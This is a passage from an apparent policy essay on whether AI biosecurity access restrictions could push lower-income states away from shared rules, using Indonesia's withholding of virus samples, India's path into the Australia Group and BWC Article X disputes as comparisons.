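Indonesia had leverage because it held samples that everyone else needed. A country without advanced AI models has little to gain by boycotting a rule on how to release them, because it has none to withhold. It may have much more leverage through data. Developers of models that predict how viruses evolve need information about viruses such as Lassa and Nipah, and much of it comes from patients in West Africa and South Asia. If scientists there supply the data and then can't use the resulting model, their governments could plausibly withhold data, as Indonesia withheld samples.

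That would also harm biosecurity, because vaccine makers need the same data. The 2011 settlement suggests a remedy that doesn't require developers to publish every model. Before collecting pathogen data, a developer could sign a contract promising the contributing countries hosted access, training or affordable vaccines.

### Why resentful states may still join

India faced technology denial for decades. After its nuclear tests in 1974 and 1998, supplier countries restricted its access to many kinds of sensitive technology, and Indian officials regularly described the suppliers' groups as discriminatory. Yet India aligned its export controls with theirs and joined the Australia Group in January 2018. It had joined the group that coordinates missile controls in 2016 and the one that coordinates conventional arms controls in 2017.

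Resentment didn't prevent India from joining a security regime once it had something to gain. Membership offered India better access to technology, a say in the rules and recognition as a responsible power. It also strengthened India's campaign to enter the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which China has resisted.

But India joined after the United States began supporting its membership, so the case also fits the view that countries stay out of common rules until they are included. Few lower-income states could expect the same treatment. India had a huge market and growing strategic importance, whereas Malawi would probably have to adopt the Australia Group's controls for years without an offer of membership.

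Membership hasn't ended India's concern about unequal treatment. In August 2026 it asked for any BWC verification arrangements to apply equally to all members. India still has no national policy on DNA screening. Neither does China, and Mehta and Hopkins attribute both gaps to weaker diplomatic engagement with the United States. They don't test that explanation against others, such as cost or a wish to protect domestic suppliers.

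No country has ever withdrawn from the BWC, despite decades of complaints about Article X. One reason is that a government can do more with the complaint as a member, because decisions require consensus and any member can block them. A government may raise technology denial partly to win money, training or concessions on another subject. *BWC Article X* reports that most recent proposals for the cooperation mechanism have converged on helping countries work together, without a power to rule on refused exports. This suggests that many governments will accept less than they ask for. Using the complaint as a bargaining tactic can still do damage if a government misjudges how long the others will wait.

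Open defiance is harder to imagine for most countries. A government that wanted to host a restricted biological model would need the weights, and the computers and staff to run it. China could do this more easily than almost any other lower-income state, and Chinese companies already publish capable general-purpose models. But they seem to do so mainly to win users, a motive they would have even if no one had ever denied China technology.

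### What would count as evidence?

An official speech about unfairness would be weak evidence that AI controls had kept states out of a rule, because governments make such speeches about rules they later accept. A stronger case would follow the same sequence as Indonesia's. A government's scientists would lose access to a model or fail to get it, the government would cite this as its reason for rejecting a rule, and it would accept some disadvantage from staying out. The case would be stronger still if the government joined after its scientists got access.

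Researchers could also compare similar countries. In 2025, for example, Anthropic served Kenya but not Ethiopia. If blocked countries later proved slower to adopt DNA screening or limits on pathogen data, after allowing for money, war and the size of their biology sectors, the difference would be worth investigating. But there would be few countries to compare, and the blocked ones differ in many other ways, so researchers would probably learn more by interviewing the officials who decided whether to adopt these measures.

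No public case is widely known to meet these standards. This is only mildly reassuring, because governments have so far been asked to join hardly any AI biosecurity rules and have had few chances to refuse. Officials may also keep quiet about their real reasons, particularly if they hope to buy from the companies concerned.

The proposed BWC cooperation fund could provide an early test if members create it. It would have to bring in new money because, as CBW Events points out, sending existing aid through a new committee would change nothing for the laboratories that need it. If the fund paid for researchers in Africa and South Asia to use hosted biological models, and their governments then became more willing to accept limits on downloading the riskiest models, that would suggest their support depends on access.
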